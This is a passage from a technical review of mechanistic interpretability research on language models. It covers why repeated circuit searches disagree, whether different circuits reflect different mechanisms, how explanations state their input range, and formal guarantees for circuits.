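| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

But repeating the search within a band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each of those circuits worked about equally well on the others' test prompts.

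The last two columns come from a more direct test. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges did something special for rare words, they should have raised accuracy mainly on rare words. Instead they helped almost as much elsewhere. The ratio

$$\frac{\text{average gain on the other four conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition where the edges were found}}$$

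was between 81% and 97%, and it was highest in the largest model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but the differences don't suit each circuit to its own inputs. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. This shared core includes most of the heads known to copy repeated sequences. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, and in Pythia-1.4B the edges that did so kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy.

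The difference was visible only because the researchers tested individual edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit. Keeping them all raised the accuracy of the strict core by 22 to 85 percentage points, because it restored many edges that the search had removed.

### How strong is the evidence for a single mechanism?

A method that never detects different mechanisms would also have reported phantom specialization, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two mechanisms. A single cue at the start of the prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. They trained ten models, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse. The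 researchers thus established that the two rules used different components in these six models before they extracted any circuits.

The procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, close to the 0.141 expected from their size alone. A circuit run on the other rule's prompts had an accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

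The control makes the negative result for word frequency much more credible, but a clean division in an artificial task is easy to detect. Mechanisms that share most of their parts, like the three that models use to find items in a list, would be a harder test.

A weak specialisation is still possible. The added edges helped their own condition by 0.016 to 0.029 more than the others, a statistically significant difference in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resampling because it disappeared under zero ablation. However, zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger than under resampling, at 0.048 to 0.069, but it was not statistically significant.

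The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last word from one run into another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the layer they used was near the end of the network in every model, where the state may already contain the finished answer. Two different mechanisms would pass this test if they produced their answers in the same format.

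The circuits also treat an edge as a single item wherever it acts in the prompt. In the IOI errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, two heads already in the circuit did separate work at another word, a difference this method would miss. It would also miss different signals passing along the same edge, which Franco and colleagues reported in GPT-2 small.

Edges specific to one band again transferred almost fully on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. These results show that different circuits can share a mechanism, but they still come from one family of fairly small models and concern only word frequency, so they don't show that different circuits usually do.

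### Why repeated searches disagree

When a model has two routes to the same answer, deleting one may do little damage, but the other then becomes essential. A program that deletes edges one at a time can therefore keep either route, depending on which it tests first.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, confirmed that the circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tests heads. ACDC normally tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When the researchers shuffled this order on IOI, 608 edges appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, but only 174 appeared in all. With another method, changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit.

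Resampling the prompts has a similar effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested EAP-IG, which uses gradients to score edges, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. One resampling method was the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset from the old one, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The table gives averages over tasks and models.

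| Change to the prompts | Overlap between circuits | Disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

The last column shows that many of these circuits reproduced the model's answers poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. Some of the instability therefore reflects failed searches rather than several good explanations. Even so, a study that extracts a circuit only once can't show how much its result would vary. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report this variation.

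The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average overlap of 0.23 between circuits that two methods found for the same task, and an overlap of 0.56 between circuits that one method found for two different tasks. Differences between circuits from different studies may therefore be due more to the methods than to the model.

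### Many circuits can give the right answers

Variation between searches matters more because the circuits they find can have few edges in common. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits with little overlap by penalising a search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. In GPT-2 small, they found two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time, even with everything outside the circuit set to zero. After 20 such searches, 11 edges were common to all the circuits, compared with 20 edges when there was no penalty.

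They also explain why such alternatives should be common. If the contributions of edges to the final score roughly add up, many different sets of edges will give almost the same total, and GPT-2 small has enough edges to form an enormous number of sets. As long as the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences in the total do not change the model's answer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their experiments show only that many subsets of the model can do the task when run alone. For example, the smallest circuit they found prefers the right name on 86.7% of prompts by itself. Its three edges lead from the input through the first MLP layer to head 7 in layer 10 and then to the output.

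In the full model, this head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. A likely explanation is that the three-edge circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so it attends to all the words equally. The head lowers the score of each name it attends to, and because the subject occurs twice, its score falls more than the right answer's. The circuit would then get the right answer by a very different method from the full model's.

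A stricter search objective leaves fewer alternative circuits. The least similar pair of IOI circuits found by Edge Pruning had an overlap of 0.064 when the search rewarded only right answers, and 0.340 when it rewarded matching the model's whole output distribution.

Comparing outputs can't remove the ambiguity entirely, because two circuits can produce the same outputs by different steps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a network small enough to check every possibility. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed this function perfectly.

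Interventions also supported more than one explanation. The exclusive-or function can be computed as "at least one input is true, and not both", or as "the first is true and the second is not, or the reverse". The researchers searched the network for both algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score therefore does not guarantee that an explanation is the only one, though larger models may be less ambiguous in practice, because this network is tiny and the search allowed very flexible matches.

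Interventions in language models can be ambiguous too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons for each question in a set of two-step questions. In one, the model must identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Replacing the neurons' values with those from the first step's question usually made the model prefer that step's answer, in this case "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each cause the change.

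### Testing a claimed change of mechanism

These results suggest a four-part test for the claim that a model uses different mechanisms in two input regimes:

1. Extract several circuits within each regime, using fresh prompts and the same method. Circuits from different regimes should differ by clearly more than these repeats do. Otherwise the difference may be an accident of the search.
2. Run each circuit on the other regime, keeping only its own edges. If both circuits work as well there as on their own inputs, the structural difference is not evidence of different mechanisms. If one or both fail while repeats from the same regime succeed, the case for a difference is much stronger.
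3. Copy internal states from one regime into the other, before the model has settled on an answer. If the regimes share a mechanism, the result should be what a single causal model predicts.
4. Apply the same procedure to a case where the mechanisms are known to differ. Without this, a failure to find a difference may only mean that the method is too weak.

A circuit that transfers to the other regime should also be tested on an unrelated task, where it should fail, because some components are useful for almost everything. Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal lowered a model's preference for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, and by a similar amount on new questions. Replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so they apparently carried no information about any particular city. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports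 a similar problem with whole heads and layers. In circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

The 2026 studies each meet part of this standard:

| Claim | Repeated extraction | Circuits run on the other inputs | States swapped | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small changes mechanism with name order (Franco and colleagues) | In effect, through many prompts per order | No | No | No |
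| Variants of one task can use different mechanisms (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*) | No | Yes | No | Yes, pairs of different tasks |
| Rare and common words share a copying mechanism (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late in the network | Yes, an artificial task |

The evidence that the two name orders use separate mechanisms is promising but incomplete. Chen and colleagues provide some support. They could not find a good circuit for all IOI prompts without the three edges described above, but could once they treated the two name orders as separate tasks. The most useful next experiment would copy the signals that mark "Kelly" as the second item into a prompt where the right name comes first. If the name mover then selected the second name, the two orders would probably share a mechanism that takes position as a variable. If the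 signals had no effect, the claim of separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

None of these studies compares a model's right answers with its wrong ones, although the same test would apply. Zhang and colleagues came closest with their extended IOI circuit, but because circuits vary so much, a second search might not find the same additions. Their patching of the name movers' queries is stronger evidence.

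## How can an explanation state which inputs it covers?

Once researchers know that a circuit describes a model on some inputs but not others, they can keep the explanation and add a condition, such as "only one name occurs twice". The condition helps only if people can check it before they know whether the explanation worked. It can also hide a mistake, because a wrong explanation of the model may still make correct predictions on every input that meets the condition.

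### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, gives a minimal example of such a mistake. In a simple version, a network receives two numbers and outputs the first, and the second has no effect. But the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two numbers are always equal.

Suppose a causal model has one intermediate variable, which determines the output and is matched to the second number. This model is intuitively wrong, since the second number does nothing. But it counts as a valid *causal abstraction* of the network under the post's definition, which requires every intervention on the causal model's intermediate variables to correspond to some intervention on the network with the same result. Such interventions exist on the permitted inputs.

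The mistake shows up on a new input, (0, 1), where the network outputs 0 but the causal model predicts 1. A researcher could also find it by changing only the second number inside the network and seeing that the output stays the same. But this change puts the network in a state that no permitted input produces, and the definition does not require the test.

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) had a similar problem. In ordinary IOI prompts, the subject is always the name that occurs twice, so "avoid the subject" and "avoid the repeated name" describe the same behaviour. They described different behaviour only when Nainani and colleagues repeated both names.

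### Is a condition enough?

Commenters on the post discussed whether the causal model becomes acceptable with the condition "the two inputs are equal" attached. One argued that every explanation needs such conditions. If a causal model fits a network on a finite set of inputs, someone can construct a second network that behaves identically on that set but differently on another input, so tests on the original set cannot distinguish the two networks. The post's author agreed, called this unsurprising, and suggested that researchers think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

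Another commenter defended explanations that cover only some inputs, arguing that networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive, even though people can easily construct exceptions. The commenter thought an account of typical behaviour was worth having as long as it stated which inputs it covers. The author replied that adding this condition would make the explanation's predictions correct but would not make it a good explanation, even on the inputs it covers.

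Each side is right about a different use of explanations. Someone who only wants to predict the output can rely on the causal model whenever the two numbers are equal, but someone who wants to change the network cannot. If they delete the part that carries the second number, expecting to disable the behaviour, the network will continue as before, and they could not have predicted this from the condition. Circuit explanations name components, so they need to hold when those components are changed. A condition on the inputs therefore cannot replace an experiment that changes the candidate causes one at a time.

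### Variables that exist only on the test inputs

Explanations with a limited range are normal in other sciences. The philosopher James Woodward argues that a causal generalisation need only be *invariant* over some range of changes, meaning that it stays true under interventions within that range. The rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches fails when the spring stretches too far, but it still explains what the spring does within its range. The causal model of the two equal numbers fails this standard even on the permitted inputs, because changing the second number alone never changes the output.

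Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from the same view of causes. They argue that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, possibly after researchers redescribe the network's activity in new variables, such as directions that combine many neurons.

This requirement is very weak if any redescription is allowed. Sutter and others proved that, with unrestricted redescriptions, a network implements every algorithm for a task if it solves the task, is large enough and loses almost no information between layers. In discussing this theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept its weak notion of implementation but deny that every implementation is a good explanation. They think a good explanation should help people predict what the system will do in situations they haven't observed.

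Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair are either the same or different, and the child has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. If the child succeeds with shapes and faces, researchers might conclude that some state in the child's mind represents sameness. If the child then fails with arrows pointing up and down, that conclusion was too broad, and the state represents sameness only within some limited domain.

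Researchers face the same risk when they train a search program to find the directions in a network that carry a variable. The variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used for the search, and a more powerful search makes this more likely because it can overfit.

Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm on every input except one. Strictly speaking, it implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception, but one could also say that it follows the simple algorithm and makes one mistake. Geiger and colleagues see reasons to prefer the second description, for instance that simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction. This is reasonable for a single exception, but if researchers may call every mismatch a mistake by the network, no input can count against their explanation. They need to decide which inputs the explanation covers before they look at the mismatches.

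### Scoring a causal model by swapping values

The usual score for a causal model $H$ of a network $L$ is interchange intervention accuracy. Over a set $D$ of input pairs, with the value of the variable $V$ copied from a source $s$ into the run on a base $b$, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[L_{V\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) applied this score to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The trained model got every sum right. For example, a test could use 4 + 2 + 8 as the base and 3 + 9 + 7 as the source. If a layer has added the first two numbers, it holds 6 on the base and 12 on the source. Copying the 12 into the base run should therefore change the answer from 14 to 20.

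The researchers compared seven causal models, each with a single intermediate variable. The variable was one of the three numbers ($X$, $Y$ or $Z$), the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. For each variable and each layer, a search program looked for up to 256 directions in the residual stream that carried that variable.

The network represented the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, the causal models for single numbers and for sums of two were each partly accurate. Among the sums of two, the model for $X + Y$ was the most accurate, probably because a transformer processing $Y$ can attend to $X$, which comes earlier, but not to $Z$, which comes later.

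The causal model with the full sum as its variable scored perfectly in every layer, but it is trivial. Its variable is the answer itself, so a perfect score is no evidence about the steps that produce the answer.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. A causal model that scores 70% could be roughly right on all inputs, or exactly right on some and useless on the rest. Suppose swaps always work when the base and source inputs both come from one region, and never work otherwise. If that region contains 84% of the inputs, the score would be about 70%, because $0.84^2 \approx 0.71$.

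### Different causal models for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues propose a *combined causal model*, which divides the inputs into groups $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$ and assigns one causal model to each. On a given input, only the assigned model's variables are active, and the others are empty.

They illustrate the idea with an invented division of the sums by the size of the first number. Write $P_{XY}$ for a variable that holds $X + Y$, and so on. The output is then

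$$O = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + Z & \text{if } X \le 3,\\ X + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < X \le 6,\\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } X > 6. \end{cases}$$

According to this hypothesis, the network starts by adding the first two numbers when $X$ is small and the last two when $X$ is medium. When $X$ is large, the hypothesis does not specify any intermediate steps, because the third line is the trivial model.

*Strength* is the share of inputs for which a combined model makes some claim. If $\Delta_k$ is the group assigned to the trivial model, then

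$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_k|}{\text{number of possible inputs}}.$$

In the example, 400 of the 1,000 possible sums have a first number above 6, so the strength is 0.6. Faithfulness here means interchange intervention accuracy among the inputs assigned to each model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and a strength of 0. Assigning every input to a single non-trivial model gives a strength of 1, usually with lower faithfulness.

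### How an algorithm divides the inputs

The researchers don't choose the groups by hand. They set a minimum faithfulness $\lambda$ and run a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones:

1. For each non-trivial causal model, swap the variable between every pair of inputs. Give the pair a weight of 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither.
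2. For each causal model, rank the inputs by how well they swap with the others. Build a group from the top of the ranking, adding an input only if the average weight of all pairs in the group stays at or above $\lambda$.
3. Find the largest group that any causal model has produced, and assign those inputs to that model.
4. Repeat with the inputs that remain. When no causal model can explain any more of them, assign the rest to the trivial model.

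In an invented example, each of the three numbers is 1 or 2, which gives eight possible addition problems, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. One causal model explains five of the problems with an average weight of 0.45, and a second explains none of the other three. The combined model therefore has a strength of about 62% and a faithfulness of 45%.

The algorithm may miss the best division, because finding the largest group in which every swap works is a hard computational problem. It also needs a table with the result of every swap. For each causal model, 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, and each pair requires two swaps. Researchers could not build such a table for all the sentences a language model might read.

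### The trade-off between strength and faithfulness

Pîslar and colleagues tested the method on layer 7 of the addition network, with the required faithfulness $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Combinations of causal models covered more inputs than the individual models when $\lambda$ was at least 0.9. At 0.8 the advantage disappeared because the individual models could also meet the lower threshold.

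A second network correctly evaluated all 64 possible logical expressions in its task, such as "not (not true and false)". It could evaluate the brackets first and then apply the outer "not", or move the outer "not" inside the brackets, turning "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)". In layer 10, individual causal models explained at most 50% of the expressions (32) with perfect faithfulness, while a combination explained 75% (48). Another combination reached 88%.

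Some improvement is built into the method. The algorithm starts with the largest group that any single causal model can explain and only adds to it, so giving it more causal models can hardly reduce the strength. A comparison with a combination of meaningless causal models would show how much coverage comes from the freedom to combine models alone.

The logic task also contains a version of the equal-inputs puzzle. Half of the expressions have no outer "not", and for those the two procedures compute the same values at every step. Successful swaps among these expressions therefore cannot show which procedure the network uses.

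Another difficulty is that the faithfulness score counts only swaps between two inputs in the same group. If swaps between groups fail, the network may use different variables in the two groups, or it may use one variable that the researchers have located imprecisely. The division alone does not distinguish these cases.

### Does the division hold for new inputs?

Pîslar and colleagues built their groups from all 1,000 sums and all 64 expressions, leaving no new inputs to test. Tasks of realistic size always have new inputs, and a list of the inputs that were swapped successfully doesn't show whether the explanation covers the new ones. Researchers need a rule that sorts new inputs into groups, and a test of whether the explanation works where the rule predicts it will.

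In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) start from a single causal model and look for a group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs swap correctly in both directions. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

They tried this on the positional account of how models find items in a list, using lists of ten groups of items and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B. Only 24% of all pairs of prompts swapped correctly in both directions. The procedure separated questions about the first three groups and the last one, where the account worked, from questions about the six in between. It was not set up to look at position, but it found the same boundary that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by inspecting the results for each position.

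On new prompts, the researchers compared two ways of predicting where the account would hold:

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy of swaps | Pairs that swap in both directions | Can people check it from the prompt alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the group in question | 90% | 81% | Yes |
| Features from inside the model | 98% | 97% | No |

The division therefore predicts new inputs as well as fitting old ones. The more accurate rule is less convenient because people have to run the model to apply it and cannot easily put it into words. Both rules cover only new prompts of the same kind. For example, a rule about the first three and the last of ten groups does not specify what happens in a list of twenty.

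A boundary can also be misleading where the mechanism changes gradually, as it does along a list, because the boundary's location then depends on the threshold chosen for "works". The combined binding model of Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoids this by weighting the mechanisms differently at different positions in the list.

Li and colleagues also discard every prompt that the model answers incorrectly, to separate failures of the explanation from failures at the task. Their groups therefore cover only prompts that the model answers correctly.

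### When a narrow range makes success too easy

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". They found directions in layer 7 that seemed to carry the final answer. When they swapped the activations along these directions between inputs, the model usually gave the predicted answer (an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78). In nearly all the inputs where the swaps worked best, "A and B" was false.

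On those inputs the final answer always equals C, so directions that carried only C could be mistaken for directions that carried the answer. This is the same problem as in the forum puzzle, but in a trained network. Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable instead of stopping at the condition "A and B is false". They then repeated the procedure and recovered the remaining steps. The boundary was most useful here as a sign that the explanation lacked a variable.

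An experiment on factual recall shows how a condition can remove all the content from a claim. The experiment searched for directions in Llama-3.1 8B that carried the language spoken in a city. Over all cities, only 14.3% of swaps along these directions worked. But the procedure also found groups dominated by English-speaking and by Spanish-speaking cities, in which about 98% of swaps worked. A classifier assigned new cities to these groups with 90% accuracy.

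These numbers are weaker evidence for an explanation with a narrow range than they look. If both cities are English-speaking, swapping the language should change nothing, so directions that carried no information about language would pass almost every such test. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the directions do not represent language in general. A faithful region is informative only if the variable takes different values within it, and neither strength nor accuracy measures whether it does.

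### Naming the quantity a study measures

A precise range does not help if the claim itself is vague. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state a study's *estimand* (the exact quantity that would answer its question), which interventions the claim is about, and which other explanations would fit the evidence equally well.

Stating which inputs a circuit explanation covers can narrow its claim considerably. Calling a circuit "the mechanism for choosing the name" implies that it is unique and works in general. But an ablation experiment measures only the average change in a chosen score over a particular set of prompts, using one way of replacing activations.

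Joshi and colleagues checked how well the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers matched the evidence. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. These figures are rough. Language models labelled the claims, and when seven did so independently, their estimates of the overall rate ranged from 34% to 66%. The labelling also counted phrases like "the circuit" as claims of uniqueness, although authors may just mean the circuit they found. Joshi and colleagues scored the strength of causal language, not how often papers overstate the range of inputs their explanations cover.

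The last item in their checklist for authors covers the scope of a claim: "This applies to: (and not beyond)". The example given is a claim about subject-verb agreement in English in GPT-2 small, which does not extend to other languages, larger models or different tasks. The earlier items cover the quantity measured, the kind of evidence the method provides, the kind the claim requires, the alternatives that remain open and what the authors varied to test robustness.

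This is a good habit, but a task name is too broad to exclude many of the known failures. For example, the IOI circuit goes wrong on some sentences from its own templates, and a label such as "IOI in GPT-2 small" would include them. Readers also need to know whether the explanation failed on other inputs or nobody has tried it on them, and the phrase "not beyond" covers both cases.

### Other models and other inputs

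Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks a related question about models. If researchers find a circuit in one model, what should they expect to find in another? Trott proposes five ways in which two circuits can correspond, and mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a possible further source of variation. Four of the five can be adapted to different kinds of input:

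| Kind of correspondence | Between two models | Adapted to two kinds of input |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Do the components do the same job? | Does the circuit carry out the same computation? |
| Position | Are they in similar layers? | Are they the same heads? |
| Relations | Do they interact with other components in similar ways? | Are the connections the same? |
| Configuration | Do they occupy similar regions of weight or activation space? | Do the same directions carry the signals? |
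| Development | Do they appear at a similar point in training? | Does not apply, since the model is fixed |

Trott tested two of these, when a component appears in training and which layer it is in, for attention heads that attend to the previous word. The test used Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in nearly every case, but their layers varied a good deal. A finding can therefore carry over in one respect and not in another. The test measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

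A claim that an explanation covers other inputs should specify which parts of the explanation generalise. For example, the circuit's main heads generalise to IOI prompts in which both names recur, but the three-step algorithm does not.

### A checklist, filled in for the IOI circuit

A reporting checklist for circuits should make the tested inputs, the known failures and the untested inputs visible separately. For the published IOI circuit, existing studies supply these entries:

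| Item | Entry for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Claim | In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads determine which of two names scores higher, once the model is going to output a name |
| Inputs sampled | English sentences from 15 templates in two name orders, with single-token names, places and objects; only the subject's name recurs |
| Ablation | Averages over sentences from the same template with three different names; MLP layers stay on |
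| Result on successes | Same answer as the model on 99.5% of 99,116 prompts, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Result on errors | Same wrong answer as the model on 15.2% of 884 prompts, from the same study |
| Worst cases | Prompts on which the model picks the right name and the circuit picks the subject, often with a kiss, necklace or ring as the object |
| Variants that fail | Sentences that repeat the indirect object; with three mentions, the circuit's average preference for it is 2.6 times the model's |
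| Inputs left untested in these studies | Names of several tokens, other languages, free-form text, and the prompts about "the keys" on which the model often does not produce the name |

The entries come from different experimental settings. The search for worst cases replaced outside activity with activity from a single other prompt, while most other entries use averages. This difference matters because both kinds of agreement changed with the ablation in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Ideally, one study would fill in every row under the same ablation, then repeat the table under a second one.

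The results also need margins of error, especially for rare failures. For the IOI circuit under mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues estimate a gap of 84.3 percentage points between the two kinds of agreement, with a 95% interval from 82.0 to 86.6. The interval is narrow because the sample included 884 errors.

With these entries, researchers can include the condition in the claim: *on two-name sentences from these templates, where only the subject's name recurs and GPT-2 small picks the right name, the 26 heads usually make the same choice as the model*. The claim needs "usually" because the worst cases meet every part of the condition. To replace that word with something more exact, researchers would need to vary the object systematically, since the object appears to matter for both the errors and the worst cases.

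## Can an explanation be guaranteed on inputs nobody has tested?

More testing could make the claim about the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit more precise, but it could not show that the claim always holds. Even the percentile bound of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso leaves a small share of inputs on which a circuit may fail badly. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Researchers have proved that some circuits stay close to their models throughout a region of inputs, and that some models reach at least a certain accuracy. They have also proved limits on how much the result of a circuit search can change when the examples used in the search change.

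### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a few sampled inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and draw a region around each one, containing every input within a distance $\epsilon$. A circuit $C$ is *input-robust* if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's output everywhere in these regions:

$$\|f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{whenever } \|z - x_j\| \le \epsilon \text{ for some } j.$$

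Here $f_G$ is the full model, and $\alpha$ is a fixed set of values that replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit. Each region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing could not check them all.

To prove the condition, Hadad and colleagues use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region. The verifier calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. If the ranges are too wide to show whether the property holds, it splits the problem into smaller cases. Verifiers normally check one network, so the researchers join the model and the circuit into a single network that feeds the same input to both.

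An invented example shows why the shared input matters. Suppose a model computes $3\max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 0.5)$, and the circuit keeps only the first term. For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the missing term is at most 0.1, so the circuit is input-robust with a tolerance of 0.1. If the verifier calculated the two ranges separately, it would get 1.2 to 1.9 for the model and 1.2 to 1.8 for the circuit, which would allow a gap of up to 0.7. Testing only $x = 0.4$ would find no gap.

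The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries deleting one component at a time. It keeps a deletion only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still within the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a version of the search that checked deletions only on the sampled images. They used four small vision networks, which recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, or predict aircraft control values from images of a runway.

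| Network | Components | Largest change per pixel ($\epsilon$) | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons (13 + 11 + 10) | 0.010 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Objects | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
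| Runways | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The search without proofs took less than a third of a second on average. Most of the circuits it found stayed within the tolerance on the original images but exceeded it after some almost invisible change to them. The search with proofs avoided this by keeping one to three more components on average.

A circuit can leave the tolerance and still give the same answer as the model. For digits, the circuit's score for the right class had to stay within 2 logits of the model's. When the researchers instead required the right digit to keep half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits held throughout the region. Much of the fragility on digits was therefore in the size of the scores rather than the choice of digit. A circuit can also meet the 2-logit condition but choose a different digit from the model.

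The networks handled all the sampled images well, so these proofs have the same bias towards successes as most other evidence about circuits.

### What a wider region costs

Covering a larger region requires a larger circuit, and a circuit that contains almost the whole network explains very little, even though it is certain to match the network. When Hadad and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ for digits from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proven circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of 34 neurons. For runways, doubling $\epsilon$ to 0.01 gave circuits with an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters.

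The guarantee also depends on the replacement values, which were all zero in these tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the replaced activity take any value the model could produce for inputs in a region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance. The verifier could also find circuits of about the same size that passed this test. A single proof can cover variation in both the inputs and the replacement values, but it takes more computation.

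### A guarantee about the search

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the sensitivity of circuit searches to the examples they use. Their method works with any search program:

1. Delete each example at random with probability $p$, and repeat this to make 1,000 reduced datasets.
2. Run the search on each reduced dataset.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, and exclude it if it is missing from more than that share. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out.

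The guarantee comes from the runs that a change cannot affect. Suppose someone alters $r$ of the examples. In a share $p^r$ of the runs, the deletions remove all the altered examples, so the search returns the same circuit as before. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps a majority if

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{which means} \quad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

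For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives a guarantee that covers one altered image. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the guarantee with $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$ covers nine altered prompts out of 100. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the votes from a limited number of runs.

Anani and colleagues state that the whole certified circuit stays the same, but they prove only that a majority for including a component cannot become a majority for excluding it. In the image example, a component's share of the votes could fall from just over 95% to just over 55%. It would keep its majority, but repeating the procedure would leave it out, because inclusion requires 95%.

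The certified circuits are also smaller. At their best accuracy on ordinary IOI prompts, they contained 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, while circuits found by the same search without certification contained 30.0%. On the greater-than task, the figures were 1.0% and 4.0%. All these circuits were correct on every test prompt.

Some of the widest guarantees are harder to interpret. The guarantee for the greater-than task covers 50 altered prompts and uses $p = 0.99$. With 100 prompts, each run would keep one on average, and more than a third of the runs would keep none. The result may therefore depend partly on how the search handles an empty dataset.

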